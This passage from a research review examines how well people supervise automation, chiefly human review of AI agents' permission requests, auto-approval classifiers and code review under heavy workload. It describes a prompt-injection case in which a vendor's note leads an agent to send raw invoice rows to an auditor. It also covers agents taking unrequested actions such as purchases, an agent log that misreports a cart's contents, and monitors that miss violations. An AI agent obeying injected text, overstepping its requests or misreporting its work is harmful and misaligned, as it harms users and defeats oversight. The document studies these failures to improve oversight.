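A more noticeable panel should help people who would otherwise not look at it, but it can hurt their other work. Colcombe found that sounds quickly drew attention to the conflict alert but hurt performance on the other task.

In *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms*, Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2025) tried making alarms less noticeable when people already seemed to know about them. Twenty-four engineering students predicted alarms in a simulated plant while keeping the water in a tank at the right level. The system muted an alarm's sound and replaced its bright highlight with an outline if the student had looked at the reading at least twice shortly before the alarm and the reading also met a further condition, such as being close to its limit.

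The students preferred the quieter alarms, but they didn't control the tank significantly better with them. The method also assumes that people take in what they look at. Someone who looked at the reading without noticing the problem would get a weaker alarm when they needed a strong one. The experiment gave students two tasks but didn't compare different workloads.

Making information quicker to reach helps with both opening and looking. Suppose a check has an expected gain of 6 and takes 10 seconds. If each second of a busy supervisor's time is worth 1, the supervisor should skip the check. If a better display cuts the time to 4 seconds, the same supervisor should make it. Easier access therefore matters most when people are busy, at least in theory.

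The chemical-plant experiment fits this idea, because people checked most uncertain alerts when checking took only a click and a quick look. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, also describe access to information for checking alarms as a way to stop people from ignoring them. But people's willingness to make an easy check doesn't show how much less often they would make one that took more effort. A direct test would vary both the effort of checking and the workload in the same experiment.

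Cheaper access may not help people take information in, since some AutoCAMS students opened every necessary reading and still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

### Compulsory viewing

A designer can block approval until the panel is open, but that doesn't guarantee that the supervisor looks at it or takes it in.

Even when the Recommender's full explanation was always in view, it did little to help people reject bad advice and didn't make up for time pressure or competing work. A panel that people must open could have a different effect, since opening it might briefly hold their attention or become an automatic click.

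The Shanghai system's mandatory level instead required the doctor to change the prescription. That can stop a dangerous order even if the doctor never reads the warning. But it also takes the decision away from the doctor, which is dangerous if the rule is wrong.

Compulsory viewing takes a lot of time if it applies to every action, and a busy supervisor will try to shorten it. Requiring it only after an alert saves most of that time but doesn't cover critical actions that the alert misses. A designer could instead ask the supervisor to enter the reading that supports the automation's advice, which is hard to do without looking at it. That would take longer than viewing alone, and the supervisor could copy the number without noticing that it contradicts the advice.

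### Taking work away

If workload leads people to neglect information, the most direct remedy is to give them less to do. Lighter work was enough to prevent this neglect among the student pilots in ordinary flight, even with the worst alarms, and among people in the 1993 complacency experiment who only had to monitor. A lighter load gives people more time to open and look at panels, and probably more attention for what they see.

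Designers often reduce the load by automating something else. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, argue that people supervising several vehicles under high load need automation suited to the situation. But each new piece of automation can fail, and someone has to supervise it. The aid in Skitka's first experiment took over much of the watching, yet students who had it found the work just as difficult as those who didn't, and they tracked the circle no better.

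Handing work to another person, slowing the arrival of decisions or postponing paperwork avoids that problem, but takes extra staff or time. A control room can't always slow down in an emergency, when supervisors are likely to have the most to do. The crew therefore needs to know beforehand which work it can postpone, because deciding what to drop is another task.

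## Human review of AI agents' actions

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work on a task by taking actions, such as editing files, running commands or sending email. The person who sets the task also supervises the agent, and much of that work is answering requests for approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for approval before it changed any file or ran any command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

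*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a permission request that is hard to judge. A user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable. Only the log of earlier steps shows what the file contains.

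### What the reviewer sees

Designers usually collapse most of the details of an agent's work because there are so many. In Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent browses the web, a reviewer can collapse each step of the plan into a summary and click an icon to see a screenshot of a particular action. Programming agents also show a diff, which lists the lines of code they added and removed.

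Reviewers who never open the log miss what it records, and others miss information that is already on screen because they are looking elsewhere. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people oversaw agents that operate a computer screen, with the agent's written plan in one panel and its live actions in another. Eight participants described switching between the panels, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

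A reviewer can also read a request and not realise what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains. The paper examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

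### Why a high approval rate proves little

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start with these requests switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users did so more often but didn't intervene much more.

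Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click by reflex, while granting that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. But the rate alone doesn't show how well users catch dangerous requests. If 5 requests in 1,000 are dangerous, a reviewer could approve 97% by refusing those five and 25 others, or by refusing 30 at random, which would usually miss all five. A reviewer who refused only the dangerous requests would approve even more, 99.5%.

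Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which may mean that they read plans more carefully than commands. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with, since it can be safe and still not be what they wanted. Users who read plans carefully still need to read commands carefully, because, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, approving a high-level plan doesn't let a user catch a mistake in the details of a later command.

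People objected to agents' work much more often in other usage data. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. After about 46% of their prompts, they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. They objected about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code.

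These developers clearly weren't passive, but they may have objected mainly to problems they could see. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all of it. The projects may have differed in other ways, but the developers' frequent corrections evidently didn't keep security flaws out.

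### Planting a dangerous request

Anthropic tested reviewers more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not what behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

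The command was in the request itself, so the testers could see it without opening anything. Either they didn't read it or they read it without grasping the danger. They were in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them less careful. The drop from 17% to 5% is what we would expect if a long run of harmless requests wears down attention. However, unless the dangerous command appeared at a random point, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the hastiest ones. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check.

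Hossain and colleagues tested whether showing more information helps. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which would have broken the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four displays.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time | Workload rating (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
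| The full details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

In the invoice case, the last display showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer had to compare that with the instruction to send only totals. People approved fewer unsafe actions with this display than with the log, but the difference could be due to chance. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, the two displays performed equally badly, with 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 for each.

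At the median speeds, reviewing 100 requests would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 64 minutes with the log. Half the requests these volunteers saw were unsafe, so they had much more reason to read carefully than someone whose agent is nearly always right. Because the log was part of the display, the experiment can't show how many people would have opened it if it had been optional.

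### How often reviewers go back to the record

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 people. In the second, participants judged whether the agent had answered a question correctly, using one of three kinds of summary, with the agent's full record at the side of the screen. They consulted the full record 14 times in about 100 judgements. Some didn't view all the screenshots when several supported the same point.

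Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when it listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The questions differed between the designs, so this comparison is rough. The flowchart may have done worse because it shows the agent's steps but not whether the agent carried them out properly. Several participants' comments suggested that they had accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable.

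The third study tested a new display based on the list of requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident that the agent was right when they missed an error.

Reviewers may be more willing to open a short explanation than a long one. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) describes a tool that explains possible security flaws in code. Six of the 16 participants opened its longer "deep dive" a total of 12 times, while 12 opened its explanations of single steps a total of 134 times. Each finding could have several steps, which exaggerates the difference in clicks, but twice as many people used the short explanations. This somewhat supports the suggestion that Vered's participants asked so often because they could request one piece at a time.

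### Evidence that the reviewer has to produce

AutoCAMS operators could always click to see the readings that exposed a wrong diagnosis, but a reviewer of computer code may have to write and run a new test to get such evidence.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this with 36 people who used an agent to write short Python programs. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. One program added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the problem, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

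Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results.

| How the review ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made a general check, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different error | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Very few reviewers did no checking. Most failures came from checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, so a count of their checks would have made these reviewers look diligent. In five tasks, reviewers had the evidence but misread it, much like the students who opened every AutoCAMS reading and still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

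The participants also seldom realized they had failed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on those tasks, compared with 10.8 minutes on the ones where they succeeded, though some of the extra time went to fixing the defect.

Each participant also had two tasks in which the agent's code visibly failed the checks. People fixed a hidden defect 12 times out of 24 when it came in the next task, but once out of 11 when a correct program came in between. In AutoCAMS, by contrast, students who had met one wrong diagnosis were still checking thoroughly after 20 correct ones. The sudden drop with the coding agent comes from only six people, so it may not be typical.

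### When reviewers' work doubles

The experiments on agent review have not varied the reviewer's workload, but one software company's records cover a period when it rose. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. The engineers reached the target ten months later.

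Developers normally ask a colleague to review a change before they add it to the main code. At this company, the number of proposed changes roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of proposed changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
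| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer continued to write comments on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. That is what we would expect if people have a fixed amount of time for close reading and skim the rest. This is some of the most direct evidence from a real workplace that people check each item less as their workload grows.

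However, the drop has other possible explanations. Part of it was due to policy, because the company was deliberately moving review to AI tools and began to approve some changes automatically. A reviewer can also read a change closely and have no comments. People still scrutinized changes labelled as AI-written, which drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to completion than other changes by the same author in the same month.

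*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with AI use. The gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, which suggests that it comes mainly from people who submit many changes.

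### Whether reverted changes measure missed errors

Despite the thinner review at He's company, the share of changes that developers later reverted (undid) fell slightly. This is reassuring, because a sudden collapse in quality would probably have led to more reverts. The AI reviewers may also have caught errors that people no longer looked for.

But developers revert a change only if they notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide to undo it. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes, of which 40 are faulty, and developers find and revert half of the faulty ones. The revert rate is 2%, and 20 faults remain. With AI, the company makes 2,000 changes, of which 160 are faulty, but developers find and revert only a quarter of the faulty ones. The revert rate is still 2%, but 120 faults remain.

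Developers can also repair a faulty change by writing another one, and AI makes that quicker. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold at the company, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They found that in the two weeks after developers completed an AI-written change, they were no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code. They describe this link between changes and later fixes as coarse, and they say that counting reverts leaves out defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Their data are therefore evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they provide little evidence of how many errors reviewers missed.

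A better measure would be to plant known faults in a sample of changes and count how many the reviewers find, as Anthropic did with commands. Another would be to have independent experts examine a random sample of approved changes.

### How far the comparison with older automation goes

A pilot watches the same instruments on every flight, and in the AutoCAMS experiments, researchers could list every reading needed to check a diagnosis. An AI agent's next action might be a web search, a payment or the deletion of a folder. Each needs a different check, so it is much harder to say what an ideal reviewer would look at, and harder to show that a real reviewer checked too little.

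An aircraft keeps flying while its pilot reads a display, but an agent that has asked for permission usually waits. The pressure to answer quickly comes from the reviewer's other work, and unanswered requests can build up when the reviewer is busy. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which includes interviews with software practitioners, suggests that people who approve request after request may do so from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than from growing trust. In the first of the Magentic-UI studies, most participants wanted to leave the slow agent running while they did something else, and one said that it was hard to go back if he didn't check immediately.

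Many of an agent's actions are also reversible. A developer can restore an earlier version of a file, so a mistake in it does little harm and checking it is less worth a busy person's time. Pilots and ships' officers have fewer chances to undo a mistake. Some of an agent's actions can't be undone either, such as sending the raw invoice rows to the auditor. A designer can make more actions reversible, for example by having the agent write drafts or move files to a recycle bin, as *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends.

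Some supervision happens before an agent asks for approval. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) anticipated particular mistakes, configured their agents to prevent them, and revised plans before the agents began. A developer who has done this well may have good reason to approve most requests quickly.

The worst difference is that the agent often explains its own work. In the first Magentic-UI study, one participant ordered a pizza with side dishes. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. Older systems can have a similar weakness. The Recommender's panel came from the same calculation as its advice, and the *Royal Majesty*'s chart and radar map both depended on one faulty receiver. But an altimeter measures height independently of the autopilot, while a reviewer may read only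 the agent's summary.

Reviewers can look at the work itself instead of relying on the agent's account of it. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers who worked with an agent on 33 software problems preferred reading the code changes to reading the agent's explanations. Hossain's display ignores the agent's description of its commands and uses facts from software that records them.

### Asking only about risky actions

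Since August 2026, Claude Code on Anthropic's individual and team plans has by default replaced most approval requests with an automated classifier. The classifier blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. The agent then usually finds another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

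In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier's advantage came from blocking dangerous commands itself, not from choosing which ones to ask the testers about. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers also stopped the other 137, plus 6 that the classifier had allowed. If the classifier had only flagged commands and left the decision to the testers, and they had answered as they did before, they would have stopped only the 137 (13%), slightly fewer than the 143 they stopped when asked about every command.

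Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings and flagged sessions aren't a fair sample of all sessions.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found no sign that people pay more attention when approval requests are rarer. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. Another saw only the ten that an AI model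 had flagged, including all seven unrequested ones. A third set its own rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Asked about everything | Asked about flagged actions | Set rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

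The model flagged every action it should have, and people still allowed almost half of the unrequested ones. Those who set rules mostly chose to have the agent ask them each time, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions it asked about. Not all of these approvals were mistakes. In each group, at least 84% of those who saw a request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it, and many people would welcome such a call. Eighteen actions are too few to tire anyone, so the experiment may understate the benefit of fewer requests over a long working day.

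When the software underestimates a risk, the action goes ahead without a request for approval. Yan separately tested a language model that sorts an agent's tools by what they can do. If a user had banned one kind of action, the model's errors would have let through 14% of the tools of that kind. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11%, but the system then interrupted or blocked 7% of harmless tools, up from 4%. Most of the dangerous errors remained because the model was confident about them.

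Hossain's monitoring software has a separate verdict for actions whose history is incomplete, and its strictest setting blocks those too. That protects the user when the software detects that something is missing. But the monitor still missed about 11% of violations in tests, and a missed violation produces no warning for a reviewer to read. Software that checked each action separately would do worse on cases like the invoices, since sending a file to an approved auditor looks harmless on its own.

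Approval requests could also show how easily an action can be undone, as *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes, so that people don't treat a deletion that has a backup like one that doesn't. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. To follow that advice, a user has to recognise the stakes before the agent starts and remember to switch approval requests back on.
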